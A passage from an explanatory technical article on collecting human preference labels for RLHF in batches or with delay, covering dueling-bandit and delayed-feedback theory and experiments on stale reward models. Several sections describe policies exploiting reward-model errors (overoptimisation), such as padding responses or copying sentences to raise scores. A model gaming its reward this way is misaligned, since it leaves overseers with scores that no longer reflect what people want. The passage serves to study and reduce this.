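The new guarantee improves on the old one mainly for very long runs. For 30 options and a million comparisons, the old K² log T is about 12,400 and the new K² log² K + K log T is about 10,800, omitting constants and gaps. With few rounds, the new guarantee is weak because it also contains a term of K² × T^(2/B), which is 245K² at four rounds and 60,000 comparisons.

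With log T rounds, the method roughly matched RUCB, a standard fully adaptive method, on five of six real datasets, which included web search rankings and votes from Irish elections. With six more rounds, it roughly matched RMED, a stronger method, also on five of the six. But Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan had to pick subsets of the election candidates and search rankers so that each dataset had a Condorcet winner, which real preferences don't always have.

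### Batching when the options are policies

Suppose a third of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The group's preferences are circular even though each labeler's are consistent, so no response is a Condorcet winner.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) look instead for a random mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In this example, the policy should give each response a third of the time. Their method, self-play preference optimization, doesn't need a reward model. It has the policy produce several outputs and rewards each one according to how many of the others it beats.

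In its basic form, the method needs new judgments before every policy update, which is impractical with people. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest freezing the policy, collecting a batch of pairs, getting all the labels at once and then updating. If batches stay below order √T, where T is the total number of comparisons, the method keeps its no-regret guarantee, so average regret per comparison still falls toward zero as comparisons accumulate. For 60,000 comparisons, √T is about 245, so batches can contain at most a few hundred pairs and collection takes at least a couple of hundred rounds.

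That is far more than four or even fourteen rounds. In self-play, an output's reward depends on what the policy currently produces, so rewards change whenever the policy does. The requirement is close to the roughly 170 batches a learner needs in an ordinary two-option bandit problem when rewards can change arbitrarily. Swamy and colleagues state it as a sufficient condition in a short appendix and don't show that larger batches fail. Their experiments, on simulated robots and small artificial problems, didn't test batching because a simulated judge answered continuously.

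Other results allow much larger batches by assuming that a reward function exists. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. Its learner uses lazy updates, which means it collects unlabeled pairs of outputs and tracks how much information their labels would provide about the d weights. Once this quantity, the determinant of a matrix, has grown by a factor of 1 + C, the learner sends the whole batch to people to label in parallel.

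The learner can measure this information without any labels, because it depends on which outputs are in the comparison and not on which one wins. Waiting for the information to double (C = 1) raises the regret bound by a factor of only √2. The number of batches is at most about

(d / log(1 + C)) × log(1 + T/d)

with the remaining constants set to one. For 10 features and 60,000 comparisons, that is about 125 batches. For 4,000 features, a typical width for the last layer of a mid-sized language model, it is about 16,000, or fewer than four comparisons per batch. This is an upper limit on the number of batches and the learner might use fewer, but it gives no assurance that weekly batches would be enough. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method only on simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with artificial preferences.

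Having many features doesn't always require many rounds. According to *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026), about log log T updates can be enough in linear contextual bandits. In these problems, the learner sees a situation, such as a prompt, before each choice, and the reward is again a weighted sum of known features. The feedback is a reward for each choice, not a comparison. The paper also distinguishes waiting for rewards from fixing all the choices in a batch in advance. While a learner waits for a batch's rewards, it can still use the prompts that have arrived and its own recent choices. A labeling team could do the same during the week, for example by skipping a prompt that nearly duplicates one already sent out.

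### Whether weekly batches lose little

Suppose a team plans to buy 60,000 comparisons in 13 weekly batches of about 4,600. Thirteen batches is more than the four rounds that suffice in the worst case for ordinary bandits, and T^(1/13) is only 2.3 for T = 60,000. The conclusion that the team would gain little from faster feedback follows only if the set of options is fixed, preferences are stable, the team can choose batch sizes freely, the total number of comparisons is known, and the reward model fits.

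The elimination methods need the same options to be available throughout, so that the learner can compare a single pair hundreds or thousands of times. This holds when a developer is choosing among a few finished models, as in the chatbot example. It doesn't hold in training, where the options are responses to particular prompts and a labeling project usually collects only a few judgments per pair (three to five in *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Under the rule above, even 15 judgments aren't enough to eliminate an option, so the learner has to judge nearly every new response from labels on other responses. Training also changes the policy, so the responses available in week ten may barely resemble those from week one.

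Stable preferences are a more plausible assumption, at least over a few months with the same labelers and instructions. People who reverse a third of their judgments after three days still fit a dueling bandit model, as long as the probabilities behind their answers stay the same. Those probabilities may shift if the team rewrites its instructions or hires different people.

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, derived regret bounds for preferences that can change arbitrarily from one comparison to the next. With K options and T comparisons, regret measured against the option with the best average win rate is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). When preferences are stable, a learner can achieve the same T^(2/3) growth with only two batches, but here even a learner that sees every answer immediately can't do better. If preferences change but one option keeps a fixed lead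 in average win rate, regret grows only with log T. Regret is therefore worst when changes affect which option is best. Batching makes this harder because the learner can't notice a change until the next batch of answers arrives.

Being able to choose batch sizes matters less than it may seem. In the methods above, each batch allots about T^(1/B) times as many comparisons per pair as the one before, while a fixed workforce delivers about the same number every week. But a learner with 13 equal weekly batches can update whenever a learner with growing batches would, such as after weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The main disadvantage of equal batches is that the first one is large, and the learner has to choose its comparisons with no information. In the chatbot example, regret would be roughly 900 with equal weekly batches, slightly less than the 960 with four growing batches. If A were much better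 than the other versions, the first 4,600 comparisons would be more wasteful. The team could avoid most of that loss by sending out only a few hundred comparisons in the first week, although it might then have to pay idle labelers.

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan assume that the learner knows both T and B in advance. A team with a fixed budget knows roughly how many comparisons it will buy. A company that collects feedback for as long as its product exists doesn't, but it can plan in stages, starting with 1,000 comparisons and doubling the number each time. Six stages cover 63,000 comparisons and take 24 rounds, at four rounds each. Not knowing the total therefore adds some rounds but doesn't undermine the argument.

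The assumption about the reward model is much harder to defend. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, which a developer could obtain by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, so labels have to determine only the weights. In practice, developers usually train the rest of the reward model too, so the features change as labels arrive, and there may be no set of weights that reproduces people's preferences exactly. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) identifies a related limit in comparing language-model training with batched contextual bandits, which is that the base model is a black box and developers care about performance on questions that weren't in the training data.

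Even if the reward model fits, the guarantees can be too loose to be useful. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all possible comparisons and p is the probability that the first response wins. κ is about 21 if the most lopsided comparison is 95% to 5%, and about 1,000 if it is 99.9% to 0.1%. Li and colleagues point out that κ can grow exponentially with the size of the features and weights.

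Ye and colleagues proved a result that is closer to how developers train language models, with large batches and no need for Bradley-Terry preferences. Their guarantee requires about twice as many rounds as the eluder coefficient, which measures how often new responses can expose errors that earlier labels didn't reveal. Halving the error roughly quadruples the required batch size but hardly changes the number of rounds. For a simple set of possible preferences, a few rounds could be enough. For a neural network, the uncertainty measure behind the coefficient has no exact formula, and Ye and colleagues used a heuristic instead when they trained a model.

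So the original argument holds almost in full for a developer choosing among a few finished models. For training, the theorems support only the weaker claim that, while the policy is frozen and the reward model fits reasonably well, the first few extra rounds should help the most and later ones less. They don't determine how many rounds "the first few" is, or how much a team loses by updating weekly while its policy keeps changing.

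An early experiment fits the weaker claim. In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, with an AI judge providing the labels. Its responses beat those of a model trained offline with the same basic method 78% of the time. But the iterative version also generated four responses per prompt and used a tournament to pick the best, so some of the gain may have come from better responses or extra labels rather than the additional rounds.

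## What late answers cost when labeling never stops

A team can also collect labels without rounds, sending out comparisons continuously and using each answer when it comes back. If preferences are stable and slow answers are no different from fast ones, the delay sets learning back by a roughly fixed amount, which matters less as answers accumulate. If preferences change, the setback keeps growing. If the slow comparisons differ from the fast ones, a team that discards late answers can train a biased model no matter how many labels it buys.

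### How delay differs from batching

In the theory of delayed feedback, the learner makes one decision at a time and each answer has its own delay. Theorists measure this delay as the number of further decisions the learner makes before the answer arrives. At 10,000 comparisons a week, a delay of 1,000 decisions is about 17 hours.

Batching is a special case of delay, in which the first comparison in a batch waits for all the others and the last hardly waits. A method that can handle any delay of up to 1,000 trials can therefore handle batches of 1,000.

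But batches have an advantage over irregular delays because the periods without feedback are known in advance. The last batch of the four-batch minimax schedule contains about 31,200 of the 60,000 trials. That does little harm, because by then the learner has either found the better option or established that the two are nearly equal. An unexpected gap of the same length at the start would do much more harm.

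The theory usually assumes that the learner knows which decision each answer belongs to. Matching answers to decisions was a problem in older work on robots that learn from people's live reactions. In simulations in *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), feedback could make learning worse if the learner treated a late reaction as a response to its latest action. Comparisons of written responses avoid this problem because each answer comes back attached to its pair.

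### Why delay adds to regret in one case and multiplies it in another

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds a term to regret in stochastic problems, where each option's average reward stays the same, but multiplies regret in adversarial problems, where rewards can change arbitrarily from trial to trial.

The argument for the stochastic case starts with any method designed for immediate feedback and adds a queue of unused answers for each option. Suppose a developer is again choosing between chatbot versions A and B, and the method selects B. If B's queue contains an answer, the learner passes it to the method, which makes its next choice immediately. If the queue is empty, the learner serves B to real users until an answer about B arrives. Either way, the method gets an answer to each choice before making the next, as it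 would with immediate feedback. Which conversation the answer came from doesn't matter, because all answers about B have the same distribution.

The extra cost comes from serving B more often than the method asked. Whenever the learner serves B, its queue is empty, so the method has already used every answer about B that has arrived. The only surplus trials are those whose answers are still outstanding. Each one costs B's gap, so

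regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most answers outstanding for that option)

With a gap of 0.1 and at most 1,000 answers outstanding, the developer loses at most 100 thumbs-ups to delay, whether it serves 60,000 conversations or six million. Little's law gives only the average number outstanding, but the maximum is usually not much higher. If delays are independent and average 1,000 trials, the expected maximum over 60,000 trials is at most about 1,230, according to a formula derived by Joulani and colleagues.

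The queues don't work in adversarial problems, because last week's answer about B may be irrelevant to B today. Joulani and colleagues instead run many copies of the method. Each copy makes one decision, then waits for the answer while other copies make the next ones. With 1,000 answers outstanding, this takes 1,001 copies, and each learns from about 60 of the 60,000 trials. If a copy's regret grows with the square root of its number of trials, total regret is about 32 times what it would be without delay.

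In 2013 no one had proved lower bounds showing that these costs were unavoidable in bandit problems, but theorists have since done so. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret in both cases. The best adversarial regret is of order √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options, T the number of trials and D the sum of all the delays. Delay therefore adds a term in the adversarial case too, but this one grows with the length of the run. With a delay of 1,000 on each of 60,000 trials, √D is about 7,750.

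The algorithm can be used without knowing in advance whether rewards are stable. It initially treats them as stable, occasionally retests eliminated options, and switches to an adversarial method if the results drift too far. Comparing a few finished models is close to the stochastic case. Training is harder to classify because the responses change along with the policy.

### When the added cost is negligible

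The regret added by delay is negligible when it is small compared with the regret the learner would have anyway. For two options and 60,000 trials, worst-case regret is in the hundreds, so a few hundred outstanding answers add little. At 10,000 trials a week, a delay of several hours leaves that many outstanding. A two-week delay leaves 20,000 outstanding and, at a gap of 0.1, could lose up to 2,000 thumbs-ups, compared with about 64 without delay. That loss becomes minor only in a much longer run.

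With paid labelers, a better measure is the share of the budget that the learner has to use before it receives any answers. For a budget of 60,000 comparisons, that share is a third with a two-week delay and less than 2% with a 17-hour delay.

The loss from late answers also depends on the method. UCB, a popular family of methods, always tries the option with the highest plausible average reward. While answers are outstanding, the learner's estimates don't change, so it can send hundreds of trials in a row to the same bad option. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proved that the resulting loss can be as high as the delay times the number of options. Elimination methods avoid this by rotating through all the remaining options. With ten options and a delay of 1,000 trials, a learner that rotates gets 100 answers about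 each option after roughly 2,000 trials, while UCB may need 11,000.

Reward models use features of the responses, so an answer about one response also changes the predictions for others. For some years, theorists had only weak bounds on the regret that delay adds in such problems. In *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited*, Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2022) studied a family of models that includes logistic regression, the type of formula behind Bradley-Terry. They were the first to show for this family that the added regret need not grow with the number of trials, using a learner that fits the model only to the answers that have arrived. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, then removed the dependence on the number of features for linear rewards. The table gives the delay term for d = 10 features, T = 60,000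 trials and an average delay τ of 1,000, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Result | Delay term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Before Howson and colleagues | √(dTτ) | 24,500 |
| Howson and colleagues | d^(3/2) × τ | 31,600 |
| Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour | τ | 1,000 |

The 2022 bound is higher than the earlier one here and becomes lower only above 100,000 trials. The 2026 result is much stronger, but it covers rewards for single options, not comparisons.

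That result also required a fix relevant to labeling teams. Efficient designs sometimes call for only a few trials of an option, and the learner then can't move on until those answers arrive. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour showed that the learner can give such options a larger share of the trials with little loss of statistical efficiency.

### Dueling bandits with delayed answers

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies dueling bandits with Bradley-Terry preferences, where each answer arrives after a random delay. If the delay exceeds a cutoff of M trials, the learner never uses the answer. The learner takes as an input ρ, the probability that an answer arrives before the cutoff.

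The learner picks the option with the highest estimated score and pairs it with one that could plausibly be better and whose features differ enough to be informative. It counts each pair as covered as soon as it sends the pair out, which discourages it from sending near-duplicates while it waits for answers.

Wang, Lu and colleagues handle missing answers with inverse probability weighting, which weights each answer that arrives by one divided by its probability of arriving. Suppose the first option wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons and 80% of the answers arrive in time. The learner then receives 480 wins. Their method initially counts the 200 missing answers as losses, which would put the win rate at 48%. Multiplying the wins by 1/0.8 brings it back to 60%.

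If lateness is unrelated to the answer, the learner could instead leave out the missing comparisons and still get 60%, from 480 wins in 800 answers. The method needs the weighting here only because it counts missing answers as losses.

It also doesn't correct for recent comparisons that are still within the cutoff. There can be up to M of these at any time, and the method counts them as losses until their answers arrive. This is how the cutoff enters the regret bound, which is of order

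(√d + M) × d√T / ρ

multiplied by a further factor that is large when some comparisons are very lopsided. With 10 features, 60,000 trials, a cutoff of 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, the bound is about 2.7 million even without that factor. The highest regret possible in this setup is 240,000. Delay multiplies regret in this bound even though preferences are stable, but there is no matching lower bound. The additive result of Howson and colleagues for a similar model suggests that the multiplication comes from this method or its proof and isn't a real cost of delay.

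A second version of the method replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network and has a similar guarantee. The proof requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of T. For 60,000 comparisons, that is more than 10^19 units per layer, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any real network.

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data with 20 options and 20 features, and on 29 tasks in which the learner had to find the best of 500 prompts for a language model. Each prompt's true score was its accuracy on 50 test questions, so no people were involved. One alternative method left out unanswered comparisons, and another filled them in with the model's own predictions. The weighted method had the lowest regret on the artificial data and on average across the 29 tasks.

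Filling in predictions can reinforce the model's mistakes, so its worse results aren't surprising. It is harder to explain why leaving out unanswered comparisons also did worse, at least on the artificial data, where delays were random and so couldn't bias the answers that arrived. The experiments don't separate the effect of weighting from other differences between the methods, such as how much each one explored.

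### A test with human judgments

An earlier experiment with real human comparisons found that delay made little difference. In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) used dueling bandit algorithms to find the best of several text-generating systems, such as translation programs. They replayed human judgments from existing datasets and counted how many an algorithm needed to name the right winner in at least 190 of 200 runs.

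Mohankumar and Khapra tested the effect of delay on ten German-to-English translation systems from a 2016 competition. Without delay, the best algorithm, RMED, needed 864 comparisons and another, RCS, needed 1,537. Choosing pairs uniformly at random took 3,032. When they varied the delay, the number of comparisons had a standard deviation of about 64 for RMED and 63 for RCS, or 7% and 4% of the figures without delay. They concluded that teams can save time by having several people label in parallel.

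This is what the theory predicts for a small additive penalty. But the test used a single dataset with a fixed set of systems, as in the chatbot example, and didn't make difficult comparisons take longer than easy ones.

### When slow comparisons differ from fast ones

Suppose a team sends out 10,000 comparisons, each between a detailed response and a short one. Of these, 70% are easy. Their answers arrive in a day, and labelers prefer the detailed response 80% of the time. The other 30% are hard. Their answers take ten days, and labelers prefer the detailed response only 40% of the time. Overall, labelers prefer the detailed response in 68% of comparisons.

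If the team trains on whatever has arrived after a week, it has 7,000 answers to easy comparisons and none to hard ones. The detailed response appears to win 80% of the time. Sending out ten times as many comparisons would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

Weighting can fix this if some hard answers arrive in time. For example, if 20% of them do, the team has 600 hard answers and gives each a weight of five, so that together they count as 3,000.

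| Data used for training | Answers | Detailed response wins |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 10,000 | 68% |
| One-week cutoff, no hard answers in time | 7,000 | 80% |
| One-week cutoff, 20% of hard answers in time | 7,600 | 77% |
| The same 7,600 answers, weighted | 7,600 | 68% |

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The 7,600 weighted answers are about as informative about the overall win rate as 4,600 from a random sample. The correction also works only if the team can tell which comparisons are hard, including those nobody has answered yet, and if the early answers to hard comparisons are typical of the rest. Using a single arrival probability for all comparisons, as in Wang, Lu and colleagues' method, wouldn't help because it would give answers to easy and hard comparisons the same weight and leave the estimate at 77%.

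If no hard answers arrive in time, the team has none to weight. Its data would be the same whether labelers preferred the detailed response in 40% of hard comparisons or in all of them. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. In its setting, a result counts as zero until a success is reported, so an option that always succeeds but whose reports never arrive looks exactly like one that always fails.

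The simplest remedy is to keep late answers and add them to the training data when they arrive. At a constant 10,000 comparisons a week, hard comparisons would make up 12% of the answers received in the first two weeks and 27% of those received in the first ten, close to their true share of 30%. Weighting could correct the remaining difference.

Delay can also depend on the answer itself. Suppose one response is confident but wrong and the other is correct. Labelers who don't check the facts pick the wrong one within minutes, while those who do check pick the correct one a day later. Until the slower answers arrive, labelers appear to prefer the wrong response. Weighting by type of comparison can't fix this, because even within one type, an answer's chance of arriving in time depends on which response it picks.

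In this case, Lancewicki and colleagues allow for the possibility that the missing answers all point the other way, which means waiting for many more answers. When delay is unrelated to the answer, the added loss depends on the median delay. When it may be related, the loss depends on how long it takes for all but a fraction Δ/4 of the answers to arrive, where Δ is the smallest gap. For a gap of 0.1, that is the 97.5th percentile of the delay. In the example above, the median is one day and the 97.5th percentile is ten days.

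Late answers do even more harm when options share features, because a biased answer about one response also distorts the estimates for others. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour proved that the delay term then grows with the square root of the number of features, and that no method can avoid this. The term is about three times as large for 10 features and about 63 times as large for 4,000.

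## What happens when the model changes faster than the labels

When a policy keeps training while labelers work, comparisons can become outdated before labelers answer them. The harm depends mainly on how much the policy changes between label batches. In the experiments so far, comparisons collected before training were good enough for simple tasks and small changes to the policy, but not for harder tasks or long training runs.

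### Why the reward model errs where the policy is heading

A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in the comparisons it was trained on, which at first come from the starting policy. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and reinforcement learning makes both kinds more likely.

Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then predicts that people would prefer it to a correctly scored response 96% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Errors also tend to be larger for unfamiliar responses, so training pushes the policy toward them. The result is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people's preference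 for the responses stalls or falls.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, detected this without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored the policy's responses with the other. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. This test probably understates the problem, because both halves contain the same kinds of responses, so the two reward models make some of the same mistakes.

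Collecting more labels on the starting policy's responses may not help once the policy has changed. Suppose the starting policy writes 50 to 200 words and labelers usually prefer the longer response. The reward model may learn that every extra word adds a little value. People may lose patience at 300 words, but the data include no responses that long, so the policy can raise its score by writing 800. Even a million more comparisons of short responses wouldn't correct this.

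*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same point mathematically. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's. The difference would disappear if the reward model could reproduce people's preferences exactly, but in practice it can't.

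The KL penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. The alternative is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran an early test of this alternative in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. Three processes ran at the same time without waiting for one another. The first trained the policy on predicted rewards, the second picked pairs of clips and sent them to a person, and the third fitted the reward model to the answers so far. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each answer could be available almost immediately.

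The team requested labels less often as training progressed. For Atari, it began with 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's play, then set the rate roughly in proportion to 5/(T + 5), where T is millions of training steps. By this formula, the rate halves after five million steps and falls to an eleventh of its initial value by the end of a 50-million-step run. About half of the labels collected after the first 500 arrive in the first quarter of the run. The team wanted a good reward model early while saving some labels for situations that only a trained policy reaches.

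Christiano and colleagues then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. To keep human error out of the test, they used labels from a program that knew the true score. Each run used 700 labels for the robots and about 5,000 for Atari. Performance was poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and seldom scores, so the early clips probably gave much more evidence about missing than about scoring.

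This was an extreme case, because the early clips came from a policy that hadn't learned anything, whereas a language model can write sensible text before preference training begins. The test showed that early labels can miss part of what people want, but it didn't show how often a team needs new ones.

Timing also seems to have mattered in the main experiments with human labels. Contractors worked at uneven rates, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that this concentrated labels on narrow parts of some games. They attributed irregular progress on one robot task to a contractor who did not follow the usual labeling schedule.

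### Simple and difficult writing tasks

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online collection using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two tasks, the model continued book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style. In two others, it summarized Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) or news articles. Labelers picked the best of four responses.

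In the online runs, the policy trained for two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response. Before episode n, the system needed

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the total. Halfway through, it needed 75% of the labels beyond the initial set. If labelers fell behind, training paused. The system fitted the reward model 20 times, once before training and 19 times during it, each time from scratch on all the labels so far.

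The system also kept at least 1,000 requests outstanding so that labelers always had work. A queue of 1,000 is less than 2% of the 60,000 labels used for summarization but 20% of the 5,000 used for the style tasks, so "online" collection was much less up to date on the style tasks.

| Task | Labels | How often people preferred the online model to the offline one |
|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 50% |
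| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit summaries. Both figures favor online collection, but both may be noisy. Each comparison used 1,024 prompts, so sampling error is only about three percentage points, but training the same model twice can produce a much larger difference. Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat many runs with human labels, and they cautioned that the online model's advantage in an automatic score on news summaries might be largely noise. On Reddit summaries, their 60,000-label model beat their 30,000-label model only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by noise or a flaw in the labels.

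The lack of a gain on the style tasks is easier to explain, because the reward model had probably learned most of what it needed from 5,000 labels. Quadrupling them to 20,000 barely helped either. The starting model already wrote some cheerful and some gloomy continuations, and comparing them was enough to teach the reward model the difference.

The style policies also stayed close to the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues held the KL divergence to 10 nats for positive style and 6 for descriptive style. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting one, far below the factor of e^25 in the early run that Ye and colleagues cite. The summarizers' behavior changed more visibly. On news articles, the share of summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10% to 78%.

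That change exposed a limit of fresh labels, which keep the reward model close to labelers' choices even when those choices rely on shortcuts. The summarizers mostly copied whole sentences, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Some labelers may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and online collection made this habit harder to catch.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched collection was the right compromise. They proposed training the policy against a frozen reward model, collecting the next batch from the new policy, and repeating.

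### Fresher comparisons in a dataset of the same size

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar procedure with models of 52 billion parameters. They collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages.

| Source of the responses | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 |
| Initial model, with a reward model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 |

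The last stage produced about 4,400 comparisons a week. At each update, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained without the third stage, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, training one policy on the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another on an even mixture of about 15,000 from each stage. Both policies had the same total number of comparisons and the same training settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

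The test comes close to isolating the effect of fresher data, because the two runs differed mainly in which responses people had compared. It doesn't show the effect of update frequency, because in both runs the team fitted one reward model to a fixed dataset and then trained a policy against it. To measure that effect, the team would have needed to collect the same number of labels with, say, weekly and monthly updates, which is closer to what Asghari and colleagues did in 2026. A third of the mixture came from the second stage, which required only one reward model update, so a single extra round might have produced much of the gain.

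Two other differences complicate the result. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expected that the workers' quality had improved. Each run also drew most of its training prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed between runs.

The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices in 74% of held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. As responses improve, it becomes harder to tell which of two is better. Lower accuracy on a new batch therefore does not by itself mean that the reward model has become stale.

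Weekly updates didn't eliminate overoptimisation either. As the final policies were trained, the reward model predicted considerably larger gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the prompts used for scoring differed from crowdworkers' real conversations. New responses to the old prompts wouldn't fix this mismatch.

### Four simulated rounds

By 2025, many developers were collecting comparisons in rounds, but nobody had systematically studied how overoptimisation changes from one round to the next. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a simulated labeler. The policy had 410 million parameters and its own reward model had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated labeler picked the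 better response in each pair. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times, which would have been very expensive with human labelers.

In the first round, the simulated labeler's score rose and then collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, scores for policies restarted from the same point no longer collapsed at that distance. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

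Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

- use only the newest 1,000 comparisons
- draw equally from all rounds, keeping the total at 1,000
- use every comparison so far, or 4,000 by the fourth round

The first option gives the clearest evidence about staleness. Its fourth-round reward model was trained on no more comparisons than the first-round one, and both policies started from the same model, but the fourth-round policy avoided the collapse, so the improvement must have come from newer responses, not a larger dataset.

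Using every comparison worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A larger training set reduces overoptimisation by itself, so this result doesn't show that old comparisons are as valuable as new ones. When Wolf and colleagues held the total at 1,000, mixing old and new comparisons was only slightly better than using the newest ones alone. They didn't test 4,000 comparisons collected in a single initial batch, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of four rounds from the benefit of four times as much data.

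Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, mistakes carried over, and the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from an average of earlier policies' parameters produced steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs.

### Reusing earlier batches

A team that has paid for 4,000 comparisons can keep using the old ones, which takes only computing time. This makes particular sense if the team restarts the policy in every round, because the new policy passes through much the same early stages as the previous one, and the reward model needs to be accurate in those stages as well as at the end.

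A large number of old comparisons can outweigh the new ones. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have enough influence. Because labels arrived more and more slowly, this window still covered most of the run. Based on the formula for the labeling rate, the oldest label in the window at the end of training dated from around step 8 million of 50 million.

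Ackermann and colleagues tested a third option, which is to keep the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy might still produce. The weight of a pair is

(π_now(winner) / π_old(winner)) × (π_now(loser) / π_old(loser))

where each π is the probability that the policy writes that response. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the winner and twice as likely to write the loser, the pair counts six times. The correction needs no new labels, because the developer can compute these probabilities from the two models.

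In theory, with enough data, the weighted comparisons lead to the same reward model as fresh ones would, but the ratios are so extreme that a handful of pairs could dominate. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001. This makes the correction very mild, since a pair that has become a billion times less likely keeps about 98% of its weight.

In one study, researchers refitted the reward model twice during training and used a larger reward model in place of people. On Reddit summaries, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74% for a model with one billion parameters and from 81% to 90% for a different model with 1.5 billion. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three percentage points.

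The reweighting probably accounts for only part of the improvement. At each refit, the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a single-run test on summaries, standard training won 60% of the time, moving the reference point alone raised this to 68%, and the full method reached 72%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model.

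Refitting the reward model every 100,000 training samples worked better than refitting it every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this was because they also reset an auxiliary network each time, which then needed time to become accurate again. A team that updates its reward model more often may therefore have to change other parts of its training procedure.

### Errors that fresh comparisons don't remove

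Even a reward model trained on fully up-to-date data can push a policy in the wrong direction. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes an idealized case in which the reward model is completely refit after every policy change, so latency has no effect. The policy's responses then determine the next reward model's training data.

A policy that took this into account would maximize

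r(x, y) + s(x, y)

where r is the current reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and s measures how a label on that response would change the policy's future scores. If the reward model overrates a response, a label on it will usually lower the scores of similar responses, so s is negative and the response becomes less attractive. Standard training uses only r. The policy therefore keeps pursuing overrated responses, and its next batch of data concentrates on them.

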